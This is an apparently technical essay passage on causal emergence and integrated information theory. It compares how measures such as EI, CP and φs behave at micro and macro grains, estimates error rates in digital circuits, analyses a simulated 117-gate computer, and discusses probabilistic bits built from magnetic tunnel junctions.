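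Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which a single grouping contributes. The main component is a noisy cycle, in which each state leads to the next with probability 0.8 and to itself with probability 0.2. Merging the whole cycle removes all of its noise, but merging only part of it is worse than merging none, because it is then unclear how soon the system will leave the merged part. Suppose a seven-state chain consists of a cycle of three such states and four other states that each always lead to themselves. By the formula, its micro CP is 0.89. Merging two of the cycle's states lowers CP to 0.88, and merging all three raises it to 1. Seven states can be grouped in 877 ways, and exactly one grouping contributes in each of the seven-state systems they built.

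In another experiment, Jansma and Hoel grew networks of 40 states in which new states connected preferentially to states that already had many connections. A parameter α set the strength of this preference, and they grew five networks for each value of α. Because there were too many possible groupings to check them all, they sampled them. Most contributions came from groupings close to the micro grain when α was below 1, and from the coarsest groupings when it was well above 1. The contributions were most complex, meaning most evenly spread across levels and most varied within each level, when α was about 1.

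These results show that a designer can choose the grain at which CP rises. The contributions of the grains generally do not add up to the maximum CP of 1, so they are not shares of a fixed quantity of causation. All the systems are small chains whose probabilities the designers know exactly, whereas nobody has an exact table of transition probabilities for a working processor or a brain.

### Causation or description

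In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel calls causal emergence "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real". Aaronson replies that no reductionist denies higher-level causes. He gives the example of scratching his nose because it itches, which a list of particles would not explain better. He says reductionists reject the idea that such explanations conflict with physics. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst argued in 2021 that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns what people can know and explain.

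To address the suspicion that causal emergence is a quirk of EI, Comolatti and Hoel examined more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology and statistics. They found cases of causal emergence with all of them, under three ways of weighting the alternatives, and EI was the most conservative measure. The range of measures is less persuasive than it looks because almost all of them combine sufficiency and necessity, as Comolatti and Hoel themselves show. Measures with the same ingredients will tend to agree, whether or not they measure causal strength. Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) had already extended the claim of causal emergence to integrated information in *Can the macro beat the micro?*

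One of the simplest measures, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, subtracts the probability of the effect without the cause from its probability with the cause. In the eight-state chain, state 1 follows itself with probability 1/7 and follows a randomly chosen other state with probability 6/49, so the measure is 0.02. For A as a cause of A, it is 1. Part of this increase comes from changing the effect from state 1 to A. If the effect is A in both cases, starting in state 1 instead of a random other state raises its probability from 6/7 to 1, and the measure is 0.14. The rest of the increase arises because the micro calculation compares state 1 mainly with other members of A, while the macro calculation compares A only with B.

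Choosing a contrast is part of asking a causal question, and some contrasts are better than others. *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The reading required that temperature but not the exact arrangement of the particles in the room, since countless other arrangements would have produced it. The temperature is therefore the better answer to what made the difference. This is a strong argument for macro causes, and it is about the world as well as about descriptions, because the thermostat responds in the same way to all those arrangements. But the argument depends only on many micro states having the same effect, so it would be just as good if the macro description had a lower EI than the micro one.

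The comparison of grains depends on choices that the system does not determine. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define emergence as the improvement of a chosen property under a chosen grouping, and accept that this makes it relative to the observer. They argue that picking the grouping with the highest score removes only part of that dependence, because someone still has to choose the score, and different scores can rank the same system differently. For example, grouping the majority trio's states by majority is causal emergence if the score is CP, but a loss if it is EI.

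## Which grain counts in integrated information theory when units are noisy

IIT allows only one description of a circuit, whereas a scientist who compares descriptions by their EI can keep several for different purposes. This restriction comes from IIT's exclusion postulate, under which every experience is definite, with certain contents and no others. The physical system behind an experience must therefore have definite units, such as neurons or groups of neurons, that update over a definite stretch of time. Counting both neurons and groups of the same neurons as units would count the same causal power twice.

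Albantakis and colleagues choose the grain that gives the whole system the highest φs, though other grains remain useful for research. EI would not be suitable for choosing the grain, because it does not depend on whether the system is integrated. In *Intrinsic units* (2026, first posted in 2024), Marshall, Findlay and colleagues derive a prediction from choosing the grain by φs. If the brain's units are minicolumns (small columns of cortical neurons) that update about every 30 milliseconds, then changing the timing of individual spikes should not change the experience as long as every minicolumn stays in the same state.

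### A rule for macro units

In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel and colleagues used IIT 3.0 to test whether grouping units can raise integrated information. They treated small networks of binary logic gates as simplified neurons and calculated Φ at every grain, in space and in time. When the networks were noisy, degenerate or both, Φ could be highest at a coarser grain if grouping produced macro units with high selectivity. IIT 3.0 used a different measure of distance between distributions, so the sizes of these gains do not carry over to φs.

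In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) grouped micro units another way, into black boxes. A black box is a macro unit judged by its inputs and outputs, ignoring the parts inside. Black boxes can share more inputs and outputs than their micro units do, which can also raise Φ.

The earlier work tested whether the system was integrated but not whether its macro units were. *Intrinsic units* adds that test, because otherwise a researcher could group parts that barely interact and credit the group with causal power. A macro unit must be "maximally irreducible within". This means that its constituents, taken as a system, must have a φs above zero and higher than that of any system built from some of them at the same or a finer time step. Larger or partly overlapping sets may have a higher φs, since a unit only has to be a genuine part of a complex and need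 not be a complex itself. Macro units must also have exactly two states, and no two of them may share a micro unit.

Marshall and colleagues illustrate the rule with four noisy units arranged in a square. Each has a φs of 0.024 ibits on its own. Without connections between vertical neighbours, a vertical pair has zero φs and cannot be a macro unit. A very weak connection, which raises a unit's probability of turning on by 0.01, gives the pair 0.005 ibits, but this is less than either unit has alone, so the pair still doesn't qualify. It does qualify when the connection raises the probability by 0.25.

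### From micro probabilities to macro ones

The next task is to calculate a TPM for macro units, which takes four steps:

1. Replace some micro connections with noise, so that no micro unit counts both as part of one macro unit and as a go-between for another.
2. Calculate the probabilities of sequences of micro updates, in case one macro update spans several of them.
3. Average over the units outside the system, which start in their current states but may change during the macro update.
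4. Sort the micro sequences into macro states and add up their probabilities.

As in the macro tables for EI, micro sequences that belong to the same macro state get equal weight. A mapping is the rule that assigns micro sequences to macro states. Two binary units have 14 possible mappings over a single update, and four units have 65,534. Under IIT, the mapping that counts is the one that gives the system the highest φs.

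The smallest system whose φs can peak at a coarser grain consists of two imperfect AND gates, A and B. If both are on, each stays on with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, each is on by mistake at the next step with probability p, or p + 0.01 if it was off while its partner was on. In the original example, p is 0.05 and the pair is in state 00.

Without the extra 0.01, neither unit would affect the other in state 00, and the pair would have zero φs. With it, the pair has a φs of 0.005 ibits and each unit alone has zero, so the pair can form a macro unit, α. Under the chosen mapping, α is on when both units are on, and off in the other three states.

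The system has no outside units and the macro update is a single micro update, so only the last of the four steps changes anything. From 00, both units turn on with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. From 01 or 10, the probability is 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003. The average over these three states is 0.0028. From 11, both units stay on with probability 0.95² = 0.9025.

| Present state of α | Next off | Next on |
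|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.9972 | 0.0028 |
| On | 0.0975 | 0.9025 |

In its off state, α has an effect value of 0.863 ibits and a cause value of 0.788 ibits under the 2023 formulas. Its φs is the smaller of the two, 0.788 ibits, which is about 150 times the pair's φs.

Some of this increase arises because α is a single unit and has no parts to separate. The pair has 0.142 ibits of intrinsic information by the same formulas, but its φs is only 0.005 because A and B hardly affect each other in state 00. The rest of the increase, from 0.142 to 0.788, comes from grouping three states that behave almost alike.

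Aaronson's objection to the change of weights applies here too, since α's two states get equal weight although one contains three micro states and the other one. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, α would have 0.357 ibits, which is less than half of 0.788 but still far above the pair's φs. Different weights alone therefore don't explain the gain here, whereas they did for EI.

Marshall and colleagues found similar gains in larger systems. In one network of four noisy units, no micro system has more than 0.044 ibits, but a system of two macro units, each made of two micro units, has 1.004 ibits. In a network of eight units, a system of black boxes that update once every two micro updates has 1.118 ibits, compared with 0.135 for the best micro system.

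### The AND gates under the 2026 formalism

When α is off, it turns on only if both units err at once. This reliability helped α in the 2023 formalism, but now it limits α's effect differentiation to −log₂ 0.9972 = 0.004 ibits. α's φs falls from 0.788 to 0.004, slightly below the pair's 0.005. The pair keeps its value because either unit can err on its own, which gives the pair an effect differentiation of 0.148 ibits.

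Mayner and colleagues recalculated the example for values of p between 0 and 0.5, using the same mapping. They report that the micro pair has the higher φs when p is below 0.096, and α when p is above it. This reverses the result of the original example, where p = 0.05. The crossover calculated from the printed formulas is nearer 0.056, but with either threshold the pair has the higher φs at 0.05 and α at 0.1. The next table gives φs in ibits, calculated from the formulas.

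| p | Micro pair, both formalisms | α on if both units are on, 2023 | α on if both units are on, 2026 | α on if at least one unit is on, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0051 | 0.788 | 0.0041 | 0.148 |
| 0.1 | 0.0054 | 0.626 | 0.0155 | 0.160 |

The last column qualifies the published result. IIT is supposed to use the mapping that gives the highest φs, which is no longer the original one. At p = 0.05, the best of the 14 mappings now counts α as on when at least one unit is on, and gives α nearly 30 times the φs of the micro pair. In the 2023 formalism, this mapping would have given 0.162 ibits, far less than the original one. So if researchers repeat the search for the best mapping after the revision, A and B form a different macro unit, but it still has more φs than the pair.

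The four-unit network behaves the same way. With the original mapping, its two macro units drop from 1.004 ibits to 0.020, below the best micro system. With a new mapping, in which each macro unit is on when at least one of its parts is on, they have 0.207 ibits. When all the units are off, the original mapping puts the current micro state in a large group that the system rarely leaves. The new mapping puts it in a group of its own, and a single error is enough to move the system out of that group. The 2026 formalism can therefore give a higher value to a grouping other than the one that best removes noise.

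### Macro alternatives from deterministic parts

Mayner and colleagues name several sources of differentiation at a macro grain. Macro units inherit some of the randomness of their parts, units outside the system can fluctuate during a macro update and influence its outcome, and many micro patterns can realise the same macro state. They conclude that macro systems often have more differentiation than their parts, although α with its original mapping has much less than the pair.

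The micro pattern can be uncertain even when the parts have no randomness. In the error-free swap pair, 00 and 11 lead to themselves, and 01 and 10 lead to each other. Suppose the pair is in state 10, and a macro unit β is on when the pair is in 01 and off otherwise. Then one of β's three "off" patterns, 10, turns it on, and its single "on" pattern always turns it off.

| Present state of β | Next off | Next on |
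|---|---|---|
| Off | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| On | 1 | 0 |

β is now off. Its effect state is "on", because 1/3 is twice the average probability of that state. The effect specification is 0.33 ibits and the effect differentiation is 1.58. The cause state is also "on", with a backward probability of 3/5, a specification of 0.158 ibits and a differentiation of 0.74. If β is a legitimate macro unit, its φs in the 2026 formalism is the smallest of these values, 0.158 ibits, while the pair itself has zero.

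An experimenter who knows only that β is off would assign the probability of 1/3. But the actual pair is in 10 and is certain to go to 01, which turns β on. One defense of the macro table is that, according to Marshall and colleagues, a macro unit has no internal structure from the perspective of the complex it belongs to, so the difference between 10 and 00 would not exist for β.

This defence is hard to reconcile with the argument for differentiation. According to that argument, the copy unit's other state doesn't count because the unit would never enter it unless an experimenter intervened. But β's chance of staying off comes entirely from the states 00 and 11, which the swap pair never enters from 10 without intervention. If such states cannot provide alternatives for a micro unit, the theory needs a reason why they can for a macro unit.

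Whether β counts as a macro unit depends on which version of φs the rule for macro units uses. In the 2023 formalism, the swap pair has a φs of 2 ibits and neither unit has any φs alone, so the pair passes. In the 2026 formalism, the pair has zero φs and fails. Every other set of micro units in a deterministic universe also fails, for the reason given in the section on differentiation. Macro units must be built from sets that pass, so none could form at any level, and the universe would contain no complexes at any grain.

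The two papers don't settle the question. Marshall and colleagues wrote the rule for the 2023 formulas and made all their examples noisy because they expected the new requirement. Mayner and colleagues apply the rule with the new φs, but only for p above zero. They write that grouping can supply alternatives where micro dynamics are "nearly deterministic". Neither paper includes a macro unit built from exactly deterministic parts.

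If the rule uses the 2026 φs, the result changes abruptly at perfect determinism. If each unit in the swap pair errs once in a million updates, the pair has about three millionths of an ibit. This is enough to pass, because the rule only requires a value above zero and neither unit has any φs alone. β then becomes a legitimate macro unit with about 0.158 ibits. This value hardly changes as errors become rarer, but it drops to zero when they are impossible. The φs at the micro grain does not jump in this way.

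An exactly deterministic machine therefore has zero φs at every grain if the rule uses the 2026 φs, but may have more than zero at a coarser grain if the rule uses the 2023 φs. A machine with very rare errors can have higher φs at a coarser grain under either reading. A low error rate shows that φs is low for a small set of micro units, but not that it is low at every grain.

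## How close digital circuits come to full determinism

No physical circuit is free of errors, so every real computer falls just short of the perfect determinism that the 2026 formalism scores at zero, by an amount that a circuit diagram does not show. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, regard artificial systems as easier to analyse than brains in one respect, because the TPM follows directly from the architecture and its update rules. Every row of a TPM derived this way has a single entry of 1, since the design contains no errors. This shortcut does little harm in the 2023 formalism, but in the 2026 formalism it guarantees that micro units have a φs of zero, because the analyst has left out the noise. A better estimate requires the probability that a real gate outputs the wrong value.

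### How gates restore their signals

A signal in a processor passes through many gates, and each step exposes it to noise and interference from neighbouring wires. In a chain of analogue amplifiers, these disturbances accumulate. If each of 100 amplifiers copies its input and adds independent noise of 2 millivolts (mV), the noise at the end is 20 mV, because such noise grows with the square root of the number of stages.

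A digital gate removes most of a disturbance in its input. For example, an inverter, the gate that computes NOT, might run on a supply of 0.7 volts (V), with 0 V standing for 0 and 0.7 V for 1. As its input rises from 0 V, its output stays close to 0.7 V, drops steeply when the input nears 0.35 V, and then levels off close to 0 V. On either side of the steep drop, a change in the input causes a much smaller change in the output. If the output changes by one tenth as much as the input, a disturbance of 100 millivolts (mV) shrinks to 10 mV after one gate and to 1 mV after two. If each gate also adds 2 mV of noise, the total noise stays at about 2 mV however long the chain of gates is.

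The noise margin is the largest disturbance that a signal can pick up between two gates without risking a wrong output. Designers calculate it separately for 0 and for 1:

low margin = V_IL − V_OL

high margin = V_OH − V_IH

V_OL is the highest voltage a gate outputs for a 0, and V_IL is the highest input voltage that still counts as a 0 at the next gate. V_OH and V_IH are the corresponding lowest voltages for a 1. The usual convention places V_IL and V_IH where the curve of output against input voltage has a slope of −1, because the gate shrinks disturbances where the curve is flatter and amplifies them where it is steeper. If V_OL is 0.05 V and V_IL is 0.25 V, the low margin is the difference, 0.2 V. With a 0.7 V supply, an ideal inverter that switched abruptly at half the supply voltage would have low and high margins of 0.35 V each.

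Most processors also have a clock, a signal that ticks at regular intervals. Flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits, take in new values only at a tick and hold them until the next one. At 3 gigahertz, the ticks are 333 picoseconds (ps) apart. Between ticks, some gates briefly output wrong values because their inputs arrive at different times, and a dip in the supply voltage may make a signal take 300 ps instead of 250 to reach a flip-flop. Neither affects the stored bit as long as the right value arrives shortly before the tick and stays until shortly after it.

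A digital circuit is therefore almost perfectly deterministic only at one grain, where the units are stored bits and the time step is a clock cycle. In steps of 1 ps, noise could put a wire that is in the middle of switching on either side of the midpoint at the next step, so some rows of the transition probability table would be spread over several columns. In the estimates that follow, ε is the chance that one bit takes the wrong value in one clock cycle.

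### Thermal noise

Heat keeps the electrons in a wire in random motion, so the voltage on the wire fluctuates even when nothing switches. The input of a gate, together with the wire that leads to it, stores charge like a capacitor with capacitance C. In thermal equilibrium the average energy of the fluctuation is ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A capacitor at voltage V has an energy of ½CV², so

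½C × (mean square voltage) = ½kT

σ = √(kT/C)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise voltage. Smaller parts have less capacitance and are therefore noisier. The next table gives results at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, for assumed capacitances in femtofarads (fF, 10⁻¹⁵ farads). The last column is the probability, under a normal distribution, that the noise exceeds the margin at a given moment.

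| Capacitance | σ | Noise margin | Margin in standard deviations | Probability of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fF | 2.0 mV | 0.35 V | 172 | about 10⁻⁶⁴²⁵ |
| 0.1 fF | 6.4 mV | 0.35 V | 54 | about 10⁻⁶⁴⁴ |
| 0.1 fF | 6.4 mV | 0.2 V | 31 | about 10⁻²¹² |
| 0.1 fF | 6.4 mV | 0.05 V | 7.8 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A figure like 10⁻⁶⁴⁴ is not a literal estimate, because the normal distribution is unreliable for events that rare. But even a chip with ten billion bits that had run at 3 GHz since the Big Bang would have had only about 10³⁷ opportunities for a bit to flip. Thermal noise by itself does not cause errors in a healthy gate with a margin of 0.2 V or more. It would matter if something else, such as a fault or interference, used up most of the margin, or if the parts were much smaller. With a margin of 0.35 V, the error probability reaches 10⁻¹⁵ only when the capacitance falls to about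 0.002 fF, and a node that small would hold about nine electrons at 0.7 V.

Laszlo Kish expected this limit to arrive much sooner. In *End of Moore's law* (2002), he argued that thermal noise would grow as capacitances shrank, while chipmakers would have to keep lowering supply voltages to limit power use as clock frequencies rose. He thought this combination could halt the growth of chips within six to eight years. Dumé (2002), in *Noise threatens Moore's Law*, reports that Kish expected trouble once transistors shrank from about 100 nanometres, their size at the time, to around 40, and that he thought random bit flips might already be affecting the most advanced chips.

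Manufacturers went past 40 nanometres around 2010 without meeting this limit. The margin stayed large because supply voltages stopped falling in step with transistor size. The National Academies' *Appendix D Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* estimated a larger margin, with the energy needed to overcome thermal noise orders of magnitude below the projected practical limits on switching energy. It concludes the same about quantum uncertainty, which requires at least 0.004 electronvolts (eV) for a transition that takes 1 ps. For comparison, a node of 0.1 fF at 0.7 V stores about 153 eV.

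### Particle strikes, faulty cores and badly timed signals

The errors that do occur have other causes, such as neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the packaging. These particles can free electrons inside a chip. A node of 0.1 fF at 0.7 V holds the charge of about 440 electrons. An alpha particle with an energy of 5 million eV frees about 1.4 million electrons in silicon, so a node that collects even a small fraction of them can flip. Many memories store check bits that let the machine detect and correct such flips.

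Engineers express failure rates in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours of operation. Suppose that particles flip bits at a rate of 1,000 FIT per million bits, a round number chosen to show the conversion. Each bit then flips at a rate of 10⁻¹² per hour, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per second, so at 3 GHz, ε is about 10⁻²⁵ per clock cycle. Real rates depend on altitude, voltage and circuit type, but a rate a thousand times higher would only raise ε to 10⁻²².

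It is also debatable whether these flips are part of the chip's own noise. IIT fixes a system's surroundings at their current state, so a model that included the approaching particle would place much of the uncertainty outside the chip. The full flip rate therefore counts towards ε only if the table of transition probabilities leaves the particle out.

A second kind of error comes from processor cores with a marginal transistor, caused by manufacturing or ageing. Such a core may pass its tests and then multiply certain pairs of numbers wrongly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. An average error rate for a fleet of machines is misleading because a few cores produce nearly all the errors.

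Silent corruption can also be deterministic. If a faulty multiplier gives the same wrong product every time it starts from the same state, the TPM row for that state still has a single entry of 1. The multiplier is unreliable by the designer's standard but fully deterministic, like a copy unit that always switches. Under the 2026 formalism, only errors that vary between repetitions from the same state add differentiation, so such a fault adds none.

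The third cause is bad timing. If a signal changes just as a flip-flop takes it in, the flip-flop can hover between 0 and 1, a condition known as metastability. Near the balance point there is no noise margin left, so thermal noise can tip the outcome either way. The chance that the flip-flop is still undecided falls exponentially with time, which gives a standard formula:

mean time between failures = e^(t/τ) / (W × f_clock × f_data)

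where t is the time available for settling, τ is the time constant of the flip-flop, W is the length of the vulnerable window around the tick, and the two frequencies are those of the clock and of changes in the signal. Take τ and W as 10 ps each, a clock of 3 GHz and a signal that changes 100 million times a second. With one clock cycle to settle, a failure occurs about once in three years. A second flip-flop in series allows another cycle and raises the figure to about 10¹⁵ years. These values are again assumptions, but they show why designers can make such failures as rare as they like at the cost of a short delay. The problem arises mainly where signals cross from one clock to another, since within one clock's territory designers can make sure that signals arrive on time.

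Because computers work, we can put a rough upper limit on ε without measuring single gates. If ε were 10⁻¹⁵ in a chip with ten billion bits running at 3 GHz, each bit would go wrong only about once every four days, but the whole chip would make 30,000 errors a second. Check bits would catch some of these errors, and the machine would overwrite others before using them, but a processor with errors at that rate in all its circuits could hardly run a program. For a healthy chip, 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore a generous upper limit.

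### Putting the error rate into the measures

The next table applies three values of ε to ten billion independent copy units. The first is the generous limit, the second comes from the assumed particle rate, and the third is the thermal estimate for 0.1 fF with a margin of 0.2 V. Without errors, these units would have an EI of ten billion bits and, in the 2023 formalism, an intrinsic information of ten billion ibits.

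| ε | EI lost (bits) | 2023 value lost (ibits) | 2026 effect differentiation (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 | 100,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻²⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁻²¹² | 7 × 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹² | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰² |

Even at 10⁻¹⁵, the 2023 value falls by only 0.001 per cent. One can treat a working digital circuit as exactly deterministic for that formalism and for EI.

In the 2026 formalism, the same errors are the only source of effect differentiation, which is about 1.44 × n × ε ibits for n units with error rate ε. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, this limits the φs of ten billion units together to about 1/30,000 of what a single copy unit can reach at its best error rate. The limit is illustrative and is not the φs of any chip, since independent units have a φs of zero. It does not depend on the wiring, because each gate adds the same amount whatever function it computes.

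For a large ring to reach its highest φs, its parts would have to be much less reliable than those of real digital circuits. By Tanabe's formula, a ring of ten billion units reaches that maximum, just under 1 ibit, when each link makes about seven errors in 10¹¹ updates. At 3 GHz, each link would fail about once every five seconds. That error rate would be unacceptable in a chip, even though each link would be right more than 99.99999999% of the time.

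The limit holds only for stored bits and clock cycles. It does not cover shorter time steps, in which switching wires are noisier, or the macro units discussed in the previous section.

### How logic operations merge states

Digital circuits come much closer to full determinism than to zero degeneracy, partly because restoring a signal already merges states. An inverter gives nearly the same output for every input between 0 and 0.25 V, so the exact input voltage cannot be recovered from the output. The gate removes noise by discarding these differences in input voltage. Logic functions then merge states that differ in whole bits.

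How much they merge depends on what else the machine retains. The next table treats each operation as if it were the whole transition table and ran at every update without errors. R and S are registers, small stores of 64 bits each. All values are calculated from the formulas for degeneracy and EI.

| Operation | Bits in the system | Degeneracy (bits) | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset R to zero | 64 | 64 | 0 |
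| Overwrite R with a copy of S | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| Replace R with R AND S, bit by bit | 128 | 32 | 96 |
| Replace R with R + S, dropping any carry beyond 64 bits | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| CNOT | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Toffoli gate | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A reset sends every state to the same successor, so it is fully deterministic and has no effective information (EI). Addition merges no states here, because S is still available and can be subtracted from the sum to recover the old R. AND loses half a bit per position, because R's old bit can be recovered where S has a 1 but is lost where S has a 0.

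Reversible gates, such as CNOT and the Toffoli gate, give a different output for every input. CNOT flips its second bit if the first is 1. The pair described in the first section, in which one unit computes the exclusive OR of both while the other copies itself, is a CNOT gate. The Toffoli gate flips its third bit if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Those two stay unchanged, so a designer who keeps them can compute AND without merging states. A circuit of perfect reversible gates has the maximum EI for its size, and zero φs at the micro grain under the 2026 formalism.

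Most bits in a processor keep their values during any one clock cycle, and a bit that keeps its value doesn't merge distinct states. Suppose a machine with a billion bits overwrites one 64-bit word per cycle and preserves everything else, including the source of the copy and the address. The overwrite reduces the machine's EI by 64 bits out of a billion, so by this measure it loses almost none of its history.

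Under the 2023 formalism, the same machine has almost no intrinsic information as a whole, even though it makes no errors and is almost perfect on both terms of EI. The overwritten word could have held any value, so any of 2⁶⁴ previous states could have led to the present one. The cause selectivity is therefore 2⁻⁶⁴, which reduces the cause value from a billion ibits to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Smaller parts of the machine that exclude the overwritten word avoid this penalty, which gives them an advantage over the whole.

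By Landauer's principle, a circuit that merges two equally likely states must also give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. This heat carries the information about which state the circuit was in into the motion of the surrounding atoms. If the basic laws of physics never merge states, an AND gate merges them only in a transition table that leaves those atoms out, so a circuit's degeneracy, like its determinism, depends on the grain at which it is described.

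### A simulated computer with 117 gates

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked out what IIT implies for a complete but tiny computer. They studied pairs of systems made of simple Boolean units, where one system is a stored-program computer that simulates the other. In the main pair, the simulated system has four logic gates (P, Q, R and S) and the computer has 117.

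In the later account by Marshall and colleagues, four of the computer's units hold the simulated state of the target, and the program encodes the target's TPM. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs to pass on, uses the simulated state to look up the next state. Buffer units hold the result until the clock lets the data registers take it in. The computer needs eight updates for each update of the target, but it follows the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

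The four gates of the target form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. This result is much the same in the computer's other states. Findlay and colleagues then replaced the target with four units that follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The new target had a very different cause–effect structure, but the structures in the computer stayed simple and stereotyped. In *Only what exists can cause* (2022), Tononi and colleagues conclude from this example that the computer is a mere aggregate of "dust", and that it cannot cause anything because it does not exist as one entity.

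*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's computations from its intrinsic causal structure, and treats them as different levels at which a theory could locate consciousness. The computer performs the same computations as its target but has a different causal structure. If consciousness depends only on computations, the result would have no bearing on whether the computer is conscious.

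Findlay and colleagues posted their paper in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025, before the differentiation requirement appeared, so their results use the 2023 formalism. Determinism cannot explain the computer's low score, because the target is just as deterministic and gets the opposite result. The two differ in their wiring and in the merging it produces.

IIT researchers have given this kind of explanation for years. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch suspected that a computer would split into many small complexes because each of its gates has few inputs and outputs, and that these complexes would exist at the very fast time scale of the clock. Albantakis and colleagues likewise point to the way computers "are physically organized". They note that any behaviour of a discrete system with feedback is also possible in a system without feedback, whose φs is always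 zero. Marshall and colleagues (2025) attribute the fragmentation to modular design and to bottlenecks that most causal interactions have to pass through. They add that treating groups of gates as macro units does not reproduce the target's structure, and that a larger computer of the same design would fragment too. They leave open whether neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the layout of the brain, or quantum hardware could do better.

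The multiplexer shows how wiring and merging work together. Its output depends only on the selected input. If a program bit sends its signal only to the multiplexer and is not currently selected, replacing that signal with noise doesn't change the probability of the computer's next state. A cut with no effect is enough to make φs zero, as with the AND pair in state 00. A stored-program computer has many such cuts because each update uses only a small part of the program.

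Under the 2026 formalism, the target and the computer both have zero φs at the micro grain because both are deterministic, and the 24 small complexes disappear. The conclusion about the computer as a whole still holds, but the computer no longer contrasts with the target. The 2025 account includes the differentiation requirement in its summary of the theory, then presents the deterministic target as a single complex with high Φ. Under the new formula, that is no longer correct when the gates are the units.

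Noise would restore some of the contrast. If every gate errs with probability ε, independently of its inputs, the target gains up to about 5.8ε ibits of φs from its four gates. The computer's 117 gates have far more differentiation in total, but a cut that removes an ignored signal still changes nothing, so the computer's φs stays at zero. But the computer has to perform 117 × 8 = 936 gate updates for each update of the target. With ε = 0.01, it would almost never complete them without an error. With ε = 10⁻⁶, about one simulated update in a thousand would include an error, and the target's φs would be at most six millionths of an ibit. Under the 2026 formalism, the target therefore has less φs when the two systems match more exactly in function. A target with substantial φs would have to be noisy, and a computer that simulated it faithfully would need a source of random numbers.

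## Deliberately random devices and neurons

Some engineers build noise into circuits on purpose, because many calculations in physics and machine learning need a steady supply of random samples. Their basic component is the probabilistic bit (p-bit), a device with two output states whose input sets the probability of each. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Non-Linear Electronic Circuits* (2020) also calls it a "binary stochastic neuron". Biological neurons are noisy too, but the amount of noise depends on how it is measured.

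### The update rule

Yang, Grimaldi and colleagues (2025), in *250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine*, give the usual rule for the new state of p-bit i, which is −1 or +1:

sᵢ = sgn(u + tanh Iᵢ)

Iᵢ = β(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ)

Here sgn takes the sign of a number, u is a random number between −1 and 1, hᵢ is a fixed bias, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling from p-bit j, and β sets how strongly the input counts against the noise. The new state is +1 if u is greater than −tanh I, so

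p(+1) = (1 + tanh I) / 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−2I))

IIT's logistic unit has the same curve. Without a bias, the two rules match when k × w = 2βJ. If the couplings add up to 1, β = 1 corresponds to k = 2 and β = 2 corresponds to k = 4. The six-unit networks of the 2023 formalism use k = 4.

A p-bit that receives only its own output, with coupling J and β = 1, is a noisy copy unit that keeps its state with probability r = 1 / (1 + e^(−2J)). At J = 0.533, r is 0.744, which maximizes φs for one unit in the 2026 formalism. Raising J to 2 increases r to 0.98. By the formulas, φs then rises from 0.43 to 0.96 ibits in the 2023 formalism but falls from 0.43 to 0.03 ibits in the 2026 formalism.

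Most p-bit machines have no such feedback, because their p-bits respond only to neighbours. If the input to a single p-bit of this kind is fixed, the probabilities for its next state don't depend on its present state, so its φs is zero in both formalisms, however random it is.

### Magnetic p-bits

Many p-bits use a magnetic tunnel junction, which is two magnetic layers with a thin insulator between them. Its resistance is low when the layers are magnetized in the same direction and high when they are magnetized in opposite directions. Memory chips use junctions with a high energy barrier between these two states so that the data persists. In a superparamagnetic junction, the barrier is so low that heat alone flips the junction between the states.

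Yoon, Caçoilo and colleagues (2026), in *CMOS-integrated superparamagnetic tunnel junction-based p-bit*, put such junctions on the same chip as ordinary transistors. As they raised the control voltage of one cell from 0.5 to 0.8 volts, its average output fell from 1.8 to 0.45 volts along a roughly S-shaped curve. Most junctions stayed in a state for milliseconds at a time. These tests covered single cells, so they do not give the transition table of a network.

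The dwell time does show how much r depends on the time step. If a junction leaves each state after an average time τ, the probability of finding it in the same state after a time t is

r = (1 + e^(−2t/τ)) / 2

For a dwell time of 1 millisecond (ms), r is 0.99 after 0.01 ms, 0.74 after 0.36 ms and 0.50 after 3 ms. An isolated junction is therefore a noisy copy unit even without a feedback wire. Of these time steps, the shortest gives the junction its highest φs in the 2023 formalism, while in the 2026 formalism φs is highest for a step of about a third of the dwell time.

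Real junctions can be asymmetrical. *Tunable Random Telegraph Noise in Stable Perpendicular Magnetic Tunnel Junctions* (2025) reports effective energy barriers of about 26 in one direction and 51 in the other for the same type of junction. Unless the driving pulses compensate for such a difference, the device favours one state. The columns of its transition matrix then have unequal totals, so it has some degeneracy as well as noise.

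Yang and colleagues used 250 stable junctions, which switch only in response to a current pulse. They measured each switching probability over 10,000 pulses. The probability curves differed noticeably between junctions, so the team rescaled the inputs to align the curves.

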